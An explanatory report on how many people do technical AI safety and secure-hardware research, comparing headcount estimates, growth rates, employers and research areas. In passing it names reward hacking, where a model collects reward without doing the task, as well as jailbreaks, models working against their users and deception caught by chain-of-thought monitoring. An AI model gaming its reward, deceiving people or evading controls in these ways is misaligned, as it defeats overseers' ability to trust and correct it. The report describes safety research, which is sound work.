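# The size, composition and growth of the AI safety and hardware-security research workforce

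## What counts as AI safety research and as secure-hardware work?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Technical AI safety research is the scientific and engineering part of that field, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Secure hardware, an area of computer engineering, covers chips and devices that protect keys, code and data even from someone with physical access to the machine. Phones, payment systems and defence equipment already contain such hardware, and a small number of engineers now work on equivalents for the chips that train and run AI models.

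Nobody keeps an official register of either group, so every figure for their size depends on who is counted, and published figures use quite different criteria.

### Technical AI safety research

Arb Research, a consultancy that has surveyed the field three years in a row, defines AI safety research in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* as technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Other lists are broader. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, includes metrology (the science of measurement) and secure infrastructure for running tests, as well as the assessment of dangerous capabilities.

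One common job in AI safety research is testing models for dangerous abilities. Before a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) releases a model, its staff try to find out whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, or could carry out a long task without human supervision. A researcher might spend the morning writing scripts that generate test questions and the afternoon reading answers, to see whether a low score reflects a missing ability or a badly worded question. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an Anthropic job advertisement, lists writing such scripts as a typical project, along with training a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measuring how well it succeeds.

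Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. A single unit in those layers rarely corresponds to one recognisable idea, so researchers look for ways to break the activations into parts that do. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* compares this work to biology and to reverse-engineering a computer program from its binary code. The job involves more software engineering than either comparison implies. One project in the advertisement is a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations, and the company looks for five to ten or more years of experience building software but only "some experience" of empirical AI research.

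Another example is training a model to follow instructions. After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers teach it to answer requests in a later stage called post-training, partly by rewarding answers that meet a standard. Someone doing this work may draft a scoring guide, try it on a small model, and discover that the model has learned to collect points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A job advertisement from Anthropic covers both infrastructure for testing new scoring guides on small models before scaling up and automated systems for detecting reward hacking.

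All of these jobs are empirical, meaning they involve experiments on existing models. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places most of the field on a spectrum between such experiments and theory. Theorists reason about systems that do not exist yet and look for properties that a safe system should have. Many spend much of their time proving theorems or developing mathematical frameworks. There are fewer jobs for theorists, and most of the junior ones are probably in universities.

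AI governance work is policy, legal and advocacy work on AI risks. For example, drafting a law that requires a company to measure whether its model can write malware is governance work, while doing the measurement is technical research. The distinction is less clear where a policy depends on engineering, and hardware is the main example.

Content moderation is also a separate occupation. Moderators enforce a platform's rules on individual items, such as by deciding whether a post stays up or an account is closed. A safety researcher studies why a model produces a harmful answer and how to change the model, or builds a defence that works across millions of conversations. The two jobs are most similar in work on the filters that companies place around their models. Staff who review the conversations a filter flags are moderators, but an engineer who designs the filter does safety research,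 because Arb Research's survey includes classifiers and monitors that block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions).

### Secure hardware, and why anyone wants it for AI

Secure hardware is already widely used. The Secure Enclave in an iPhone or MacBook ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device, which also helps deter theft. Many video games rely on a trusted platform module to stop players from cheating. Google uses a hardware-based check to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, gives these examples but warns that such commercial products are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the machine.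 AI chips often need to withstand that kind of attacker.

One reason to want secure hardware for AI is to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and the model's design can run the model without paying to train it. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide for security professionals, says a thief could use an unreleased model for cyberattacks or produce a version without its safeguards. Thieves might use exotic methods, such as reading a chip's side channels (information that leaks through timing, power use or emissions), but an employee could also just copy files to a personal account. Secure hardware helps against only some of these methods. It can make weights unreadable to someone who opens up a server, but stopping an employee who is authorized to access the files takes access rules and monitoring.

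The other reason is to let a company prove to a regulator, or a state prove to a rival, that it has not trained a certain kind of model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that frontier AI needs a very large number of specialised chips from a highly concentrated supply chain, which makes the chips a natural place to check. A cloud provider could act as a trusted intermediary within one country, but in checks between countries there may be nobody whom every party would allow to look so deeply into its AI programme. Hardware that confirms compliance without revealing how a developer builds its models would avoid this problem, provided that all sides can satisfy themselves that it contains no back door.

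Export controls create a more immediate demand. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but according to CNAS, officials and exporters in late 2024 had no reliable way to know who held a chip once it left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Because the government could not tell one foreign user from another, it applied its rules to all of them.

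A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or around an AI chip that reports, proves or limits how the chip is used. For instance, it might confirm that a chip is outside a given country, or stop a chip from working without a valid licence. The category includes both good and bad ideas. CNAS contrasts the Secure Enclave, which protects its owner, with the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. Some proposals have been developed. Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, traces location checking from a think tank's report to the US government's AI Action Plan and then to Nvidia, which developed it as a feature.

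CNAS points out that guarding weights and verifying chip use require much of the same research because the attacks are largely the same. An important difference is that a developer guarding its weights wants the protection to work, whereas the owner of a chip that reports on its own use may be trying to defeat the reporting. Engineers can move between the two problems fairly easily, and those who do will appear in different counts at different times.

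### FTEs, stocks and flows

Many people in both fields spend only part of their working time on them, so counts often use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is a year of full-time work, whether by one person or split among several. Chaver, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against the gravest risks, equivalent to roughly 40 to 60 FTEs. That would average a third to a half of a working year per person. She calls her investigation relatively shallow, and the conversion from people to FTEs is a guess.

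Short placements have the same effect. If 100 people each spend three months on a fellowship (a funded placement in which a newcomer does research under a mentor), they supply 25 FTEs over the year, although a press release could truthfully mention 100 researchers. Even a full-time post includes work other than research. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, the researcher Scott Emmons divides his time between research, reading papers, administration and service, such as advising undergraduates and reviewing other people's papers. An FTE measures total time in the job, so it doesn't show how much of that time goes into experiments.

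The number of people in post on a given day is a stock. The numbers who join and leave over a year are flows. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + people who joined − people who left

A field that starts the year with 1,000 people, gains 200 and loses 80 ends it with 1,120, which is 12% growth. Counting only the 200 who joined would give 20%.

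Stock and flow are easy to confuse when the evidence comes from training programmes and employers. A programme's graduates are a flow, and they add to the stock only if they find work in the field and were not already in it. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a frontier developer is a hire for the developer and a loss for the nonprofit, but the field's stock does not change.

### How the boundary moves the count

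Three people serve as examples: a security engineer who protects model weights at a frontier developer, a doctoral student who works on robustness, and a chip architect at a company that sells AI chips.

Arb Research would leave out security engineers, because its survey omits misuse, automated cybersecurity and highly secured data centres, which it regards as closer to policy or products. 80,000 Hours treats security workers as part of AI safety, since many of the worst outcomes would begin with a security failure. Chaver would also count security engineers, because her subject is the protection of information systems against unauthorised use. A count of secure-hardware workers would include them only if their jobs involve the machines themselves. Whether security engineers are included can change a total considerably. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model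 weights*, Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people early in its expansion, and the company planned to double it soon.

The doctoral student is harder to classify. Robustness research tries to keep a neural network's behaviour steady on inputs unlike those it has seen before. 80,000 Hours includes it among the approaches to AI safety, and notes that much relevant academic work does not carry the label, so she counts if the test is the content of her research. Arb Research goes by purpose. By that test, she counts if she hopes to prevent large-scale harm from future systems, and probably not if she wants a camera to recognise road signs in fog, though the mathematics may be identical. Someone who compiles a total from the staff pages of safety organisations will most likely miss her in either case. Chaver, who sets aside work that relies on heavy machine-learning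 research, would exclude her.

Whether a chip architect counts depends on what she designs and why. *AI hardware*, by 80,000 Hours, treats chip expertise as part of AI governance, and the tasks it lists include designing schemes to monitor computing power and building prototypes of new hardware security features. An architect who builds such a prototype therefore does governance work by that guide's definition and secure-hardware work by any ordinary one. If she instead designs a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret key and on which all its other security claims depend, for commercial customers worried about ordinary hackers, she still does secure-hardware work. But 80,000 Hours limited its estimate of the hardware field to people focused on existential risk (and left out operations staff), and Chaver applied a similar test, so neither would count her. An architect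 who works only on making chips faster meets none of these definitions.

Depending on the definition used, these three people add anywhere from zero to three to a total. The definition matters more for post-training. Arb Research puts the post-training teams at most of the AI companies at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", a fair qualification because training a model to follow instructions also makes it a better product. Two estimates for the same year can therefore differ by more than 500 FTEs if one counts all of these people as safety researchers and the other counts none.

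### Why the two groups are considered together

Proposals to verify agreements on AI need both safety research and secure-hardware work. Suppose two states agree that every training run above a certain size requires outside monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities, a kind of rule that 80,000 Hours mentions as a way to restrain an arms race. Inspectors would have to establish how large a run was, which is a question about chips and cryptography, and what the resulting model can do, which is a question for safety researchers. They could not tell from a truthful record of a chip's activity whether a model would help to build a weapon, nor could they learn about a model that a state trained in secret by testing the one it handed over, however thoroughly.

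Both groups also draw on security specialists. Verification needs people who know hardware security and cryptography, and others who will attack the systems to find their weaknesses. Safety research needs people who think in a similar way for AI control, the study of how to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is working against its users. 80,000 Hours reports that people with a security background are scarce throughout the field, most acutely in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. A specialist who takes a job on chips is not available for AI control, so unless more specialists come in from outside, one group can grow by taking people the other needs.

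## How many people do technical AI safety research?

About 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety research in September 2025, according to the most detailed count so far. The count covers organisations known for safety work but misses many university researchers and some company staff, so the true figure is probably higher, perhaps by half.

### A count of organisations

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the technical AI safety organisations he could find, with the year each one began and his estimate of its FTEs. He searched with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then visited the organisations' websites himself. He based each estimate on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and what its people had published, and called it "an intuitive guess based on this information".

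The list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs. (The published table has only 69 rows, but they add up to 629.) Three of the organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had closed or given up technical research by 2025, which leaves 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. Most of the organisations are small. The active ones average nine FTEs, and a few rows each represent a single researcher.

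The figures for individual organisations can be very inaccurate. The first version of the list mistakenly included the research nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The corrected table has one row for Apart, with 30. The list also includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which run training programmes and shared workspaces. Some of those people presumably support research without doing any themselves.

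McAleese's second list, of non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, comes to about 500 FTEs, for a total of 1,100 across both lists. The second list is less reliable than the first because many of its organisations study AI in general. For instance, he counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. McAleese said he might have overestimated in some cases and offered to lower the figure.

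### How fast the field has grown

Three years earlier, McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, had arrived at about 300 technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. If g is the yearly growth rate of the technical group, then

300 × (1 + g)³ = 604, so g = (604 / 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26

That is growth of 26% a year, or a doubling every three years. In 2022 he thought the field could reach 1,000 technical researchers by the end of the decade. Growing 26% a year from 604 researchers, it would reach 1,000 in late 2027.

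His 2025 post has a lower growth rate. He plotted the number of organisations and FTEs in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted exponential curves, which assume the same percentage growth each year. The curves rise by 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs.

The FTE curve has a serious flaw. McAleese knew roughly how big each organisation was in 2025 but not in earlier years, so he gave each one its 2025 size in every year since it began. His graph therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company opened. The other organisations on the list that existed in 2010 have 20 FTEs between them, so the total grows from 50 in 2010 to 604 in 2025, or 18% a year. If DeepMind started with one safety researcher instead of 30, the 2010 total falls to 21 and the growth rate rises to 25% a year.

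The list implies 56 FTEs for 2015, but a commenter who remembered that year guessed that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. He suggested it would be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly, which is close to what he had done in 2022, but said this would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

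The same assumption hides recent growth. Organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs. The total therefore grows from 386 to 604 in three years, or 16% a year, and all of that growth comes from new organisations because the method assumes that existing ones did not expand. Anthropic's safety teams almost certainly grew between 2022 and 2025, but none of that growth appears on the graph.

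Comparing the two headcounts avoids this problem but has others. In 2022 McAleese listed 20 technical organisations, plus a line of about 80 people for independent researchers, other academics and trainees. The 2025 list has no such line, which makes the growth look too small. But it includes 39 groups that already existed in 2022, nearly twice as many as he listed at the time, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching.

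Growth of 20% to 30% a year seems a fair estimate for organisations that specialise in safety. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS says that "deployed research talent" is growing 25% a year, the middle of that range. He doesn't explain how he got the figure, and it may not be independent of McAleese's estimate, since McAleese thanks him for sharing data on safety organisations.

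For non-technical work, McAleese fitted a straight line but described it as growth of about 30% a year. On a straight line, the percentage growth rate falls as the field gets larger. A field that adds 40 people a year grows by 40% when it goes from 100 to 140, but by less than 9% from 460 to 500. The 30% might serve as an average over the whole period, but it is unsuitable for predicting the next few years. His two headcounts, 100 and 500, would imply growth of 71% a year, though much of that growth probably comes from counting a wider range of organisations.

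Nobody seems to have repeated the count as of October 2026. If technical FTEs kept growing by 21% to 26% a year, they would have risen from 604 to roughly 730–760 by September 2026. This estimate uses the same definition as the original count and has the same gaps.

### What the count leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, raised one of the more detailed objections. The researcher wrote that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, and so missed the many academics who work on safety more or less full time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The researcher added that the count omitted Chinese groups, including some that openly describe themselves as AI safety institutes, and would have put CHAI itself at 18 FTEs rather than McAleese's 10.

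McAleese accepted the main point. He gave the example of someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. She would not appear in his count, though part of her work clearly belongs there. He said he might add an "other" category to account for such cases.

Commenters also doubted the figures for companies. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed, and another was surprised that the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic were so low. McAleese explained that he counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and partly inferred their size from their published research. He acknowledged that a company could have many staff who work on safety some of the time, and that together they might add many FTEs.

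The commenters' combined figure for CHAI and DeepMind is 45% higher than McAleese's. This is weak evidence about the rest of the list, since people are more likely to comment when an entry is too low than when it is about right.

Another commenter tried to estimate the total error from past revisions to the counts. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. By 2025, his estimate for 2016 had risen to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if each new count finds people who were already in the field, the latest one must also be missing people, and that past revisions suggest an undercount of 50% to 100%. If that means the true figure is 50% to 100% above the latest count, it would be 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

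McAleese replied that he had revised the figures partly because he had found more organisations, and partly because he had started assuming that each one had its present size in every past year, which inflates the estimate for 2016 but doesn't affect the one for 2025. The second change considerably weakens the argument. An undercount of about half is easier to defend than one of 100%, because it roughly matches the two corrections above and allows for some unlisted academics.

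80,000 Hours has been more open about the uncertainty. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* put the number working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe at around 400. About three quarters of them, or 300 people, did technical research, which matches McAleese's figure for 2022. 80,000 Hours gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000 for the total, which is half to two and a half times the central estimate. The same proportions applied to 604 would give a range of about 300 to 1,500.

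### Safety staff at four developers

Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. The columnist Parmy Olson asked for the estimate in March 2026 after the companies would not give her figures, and she published it in her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources.

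The criteria were deliberately generous. They covered people who align models with human values, keep AI tools secure or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" who might work on safety.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, and again declined to offer better ones. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

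The companies may well be right, since a search of public profiles will miss staff who keep theirs vague, and Olson calls the result a rough approximation. But they have an obvious interest in a higher number, and "embedded" safety work is very hard to check from outside. Arb Research's figure of more than 500 FTEs in post-training gives an idea of how many people could be either counted as safety researchers or left out.

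Adding the 373 to McAleese's 604, for a total of nearly 1,000 safety researchers, would count some people twice, because McAleese already includes 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. (He has no row for xAI.) Replacing those 85 with the 373 gives 892, which isn't much better. That total would include security staff and bug hunters only at the four companies, and it would mix a count of people with a count of FTEs.

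Glass.ai's total is more than four times McAleese's for the same companies, and three times as high for Anthropic alone. Six months of hiring could explain a little of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. Anyone who quotes a figure for safety staff at a frontier developer should therefore say whether it includes security and user protection.

### Counting papers instead of people

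Searching publications can find academics whom a list of organisations misses. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in a large collection of academic work. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 such articles were published between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year.

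ETO used a very broad definition and says that its model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, mentions clusters of papers on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. Many people who write such papers would not call themselves AI safety researchers, and McAleese would not have looked for them. In other respects ETO's total is too low, because it leaves out research that companies keep private and articles published only in Chinese.

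There is no simple way to turn 45,000 articles into a number of people. Most papers have several authors, a productive author may appear on ten papers in a year, and a professor who writes one safety paper may spend the rest of her time on something else. Article counts are more useful for finding gaps in headcounts. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of the world's safety articles from 2019 to 2024, according to newer data on ETO's *AI safety* page. McAleese's technical list has one group in China, at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs. Differences in definition are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

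China's output is also growing faster. The number of safety articles with Chinese authors rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. A headcount that relies on English-language websites and personal knowledge of American and British researchers will therefore tend to miss more of the field each year.

Growth looks different under a narrower definition of AI safety. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026. It classified 2,328 as AI safety papers, with fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories. There were 9 in 2019, 101 in 2023, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026 before NeurIPS had taken place. AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

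Most of these papers came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine had some link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, although the search probably missed around a tenth of such links. This is the best evidence that McAleese's method misses a large and growing group. In a 2024 forum thread about an old estimate of 400 people, he wrote that safety work in academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations, and that the true number could be much higher than his model implied.

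Counts of conference papers, by contrast, miss the many safety organisations that publish their work as reports or blog posts and never submit it to a conference. For example, only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, even though McAleese lists 10 FTEs at Redwood Research, which works mainly on that subject.

### Compared with AI research as a whole

By any of these measures, safety is a small part of AI research. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors in 2025. McAleese's 604 FTEs would be 2.4% of those authors if every one of them had a paper at the conference. Many did not, and NeurIPS is only one conference, so the proportion of all AI researchers who work at safety organisations must be lower.

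An estimated 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026, according to *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is about 860 for every FTE on McAleese's list, even though his list covers the whole world.

Rathinam and Kinoshita based their figure on job advertisements. They trained a classifier to recognise postings for work that contributes directly to building AI systems, rather than work that only uses them. They then calculated the share of such postings in each occupation and applied it to everyone employed in that occupation. For instance, about 52% of postings for data scientists described AI development, so the method counts roughly half of the country's data scientists. This assumes that existing jobs resemble advertised ones, which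 Rathinam and Kinoshita admit nobody has tested directly for AI roles.

Few of these 519,000 people do research. The most common jobs among them are data scientist and data engineer, and many are managers. The total depends heavily on the definition. CSET's previous method, which used occupation alone, would have given nearly 28 million. The comparison with McAleese's count gives a sense of scale, but it is a poor guide to the balance between researchers who make AI more capable and those who make it safer. The 3.4% of staff at four developers is more relevant to that balance.

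It is harder to say whether safety's share is growing. The number of papers accepted at the three conferences rose from 2,701 in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025, or about 29% a year. A commenter on McAleese's post thought that research on AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year, partly because the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. Frontier developers have expanded faster still. Kidd says in *AI safety undervalues founders* that they grew by a factor of two to three each year after 2022. By the commenter's figures, OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, which is closer to a factor of 1.8 each year.

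Specialist safety organisations have therefore grown no faster than AI research in general, and much more slowly than the companies whose models they study. ETO's data suggest that broadly defined safety research has only kept pace, at about 2% of all AI articles in both editions, while the conference papers suggest that safety's share has risen steeply. Both can be true if newer topics, such as interpretability and training language models to behave well, are growing quickly inside universities while older ones, such as fairness, grow more slowly. In that case, the number of people who do some safety research is rising faster than the number employed to do it at an organisation on McAleese's list.

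### The estimates side by side

| Source | Date | Estimate | What it covers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | September 2022 | About 300 technical researchers | Full-time researchers at 20 organisations, plus independents and some academics | Too low, since he later found more groups that already existed |
| 80,000 Hours | January 2023 | About 400 people (90% interval 200 to 1,000), three quarters of them technical | People working directly to prevent an AI-related existential catastrophe | Unclear, and the interval is wide |
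| McAleese | September 2025 | 604 technical FTEs | Staff at 67 active organisations known for technical safety work | Too low, perhaps by half, mainly because of missing academics, Chinese groups and company staff |
| Glass.ai, in Olson | March 2026 | 373 people | Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including security, user protection and temporary fellows | Probably too low for safety work of every kind, and too high for technical research alone |
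| ETO | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 articles | English-language articles on safety, fairness, explainability and related subjects | Too high for safety research in the narrow sense, though it omits private and Chinese-language work |
| Papers at ICLR and ICML | 2026 | 999 papers | Accepted papers that a language model classed as AI safety | Too low for the field's output, since much of it never goes to a conference |

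## Where do safety researchers work, on what, and how experienced are they?

In the 2025 headcount, non-profits employ more technical AI safety researchers than any other kind of organisation. Frontier developers may employ more, but they keep their figures secret and outside estimates differ widely. There is plenty of information on what safety researchers study, though it doesn't provide a total, and very little on which countries they work in or how experienced they are.

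### Employers

The table of organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has no column for the type of employer, but most of the entries are easy to sort. The 604 FTEs divide roughly as follows:

| Employer | FTEs | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | 254 | 42% | METR (31), Apart Research (30), MATS (20) |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group at Cambridge (15) |
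| Frontier developers | 90 | 15% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15), Meta (5) |
| Other companies | 73 | 12% | Goodfire (29), Conjecture (10) |
| Government | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

Some of these choices are debatable. The university row includes a student group at Harvard, for instance, and the non-profit row includes training programmes.

The 15% share for frontier developers is the least reliable. McAleese counts 85 people at these companies, while Glass.ai's much broader count is 373. Using Glass.ai's count would raise frontier developers' share of the total to 42% and lower non-profits' share to 28%. The true share for frontier developers is probably between 15% and 42%, so it is unclear whether they or non-profits employ more people.

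Independent researchers are almost absent, since someone who works alone on a grant has no team page for McAleese to find.

McAleese's estimate of the government share is too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, now claims more than 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's figure, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile reprinted in the Indian Express, puts AISI's entire workforce at roughly 100, but the higher figure is more likely to be right because the institute should know its own size. With 100 researchers at AISI instead of 50, governments would employ about 15% of the total.

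Its American counterpart, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has less than a third as many staff as AISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That suggests a few dozen people. McAleese lists CAISI only among non-technical organisations, with 10 FTEs, although it tests unreleased models and its safety work is led by Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

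Money probably explains much of the difference in size. AISI has £66 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI has had $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill before the House would give the centre $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, but none appears on McAleese's technical list.

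### Subjects

McAleese assigned each organisation a single subject. By that method, 122 FTEs work on interpretability, 100 on evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave), and 82 on the safety of language models. Another 190 are in a miscellaneous category, mostly experimental work that covers several subjects. These four categories make up 82% of the total. AI control has 11 FTEs, and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals, has 8.

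McAleese names language-model safety among the top three categories by FTEs, but evaluations rank above it in his published table. The difference is due to AISI, because he counts all 50 of its FTEs under evaluations, even though AISI also researches alignment and control. Similarly, he counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, though the company works on much else. His figure of 11 FTEs for AI control is therefore certainly too low.

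Arb Research's 2025 survey divides the field more finely, into 74 research agendas, and has FTE estimates for 63 of them. The largest group is the post-training teams, at more than 500. These are some of the other estimates, from large to small:

| Agenda | What researchers do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out which calculations inside a model produce its behaviour | 100–200 |
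| Capability evaluations | Test what a model is able to do | 100+ |
| Red-teaming | Attack current models to find out how they fail | 100+ |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors that block harmful use | 100+ |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to do harm | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how people and AI systems form concepts | 1–10 |
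| Human inductive biases | Compare how models and human brains learn | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

The lower ends of the 63 estimates add up to about 1,140 FTEs, nearly twice McAleese's total, and the upper ends add up to about 2,870, even with "100+" counted as exactly 100. Neither sum includes the post-training teams.

Both sums count many people several times. *Methodology*, Arb Research's account of how it made the survey, explains that the same people and work can appear under more than one agenda. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a research group at Berkeley, appears under at least five. Two interpretability agendas have the same range, 30 to 60 FTEs, and their lists of researchers begin with the same seven names. One of the seven is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who presumably spends little time on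 interpretability.

Another reason the ranges are tenfold is that Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. It is also hard to decide where an agenda ends. Almost anyone who experiments on a reasoning model could count as working on chain-of-thought monitoring, while a strict definition might leave only a dozen people. The ranges are good enough to show that reverse engineering has far more researchers than natural abstractions, but too wide to show whether control has more than chain-of-thought monitoring.

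### Countries and seniority

Neither McAleese nor Arb Research recorded where researchers live or how long they have worked, so there are no overall percentages for either.

AISI, the London Initiative for AI Safety and the group that McAleese places at Cambridge have 75 of his 604 FTEs, or 12%. Using AISI's own figure for its staff would raise this to 19%. Both figures exclude Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, so Britain's full share is probably higher. Government posts are not equally open to everyone. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that security clearance rules can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

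Evidence on researchers' seniority is limited to scattered examples. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), was 25 when the New York Times profiled the institute. AISI's chief scientist and research director, by contrast, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In October 2026 AISI advertised eight openings, including an engineering lead, a workstream lead and a senior software engineer. Employers elsewhere say they are short of people experienced enough to supervise newcomers. That suggests a young workforce, but the evidence doesn't show whether a third of researchers are juniors or two thirds.

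### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

There is better evidence on which kinds of researcher employers want. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 people in the field, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, to test a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders. They found it only partly true. They divided researchers into three types to describe what employers were looking for.

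Connectors, such as Christiano, devise new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez of Anthropic, run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose the next experiment well. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute more by managing people and projects or by communicating. Few people fit a single type, and experienced researchers are especially hard to classify.

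Safety teams at frontier developers most wanted experienced iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. They also expected very good software skills, since a weak programmer can easily get lost in a huge codebase. Organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs also wanted iterators, though not necessarily very experienced ones. Most had grown from one connector's idea and had little need for another connector. Organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs most wanted amplifiers, and this need became strong at around 20 employees, when the founders could no longer manage everyone.

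Universities also wanted iterators most, but valued connectors more than companies or small non-profits did. They especially liked research relating today's language models to older ideas in artificial intelligence. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few established directions to speculative new ones. From this, yams and colleagues inferred that these funders would rather support iterators than connectors, though the funders may not have put it that way.

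Connectors were in low demand partly because employers doubted their quality. One interviewee said there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Most organisations would still have made an exception for a connector with a strong record.

A commenter on the report pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need biases the results, because people who might found new organisations will look unnecessary, however useful they are to the field. yams and colleagues replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

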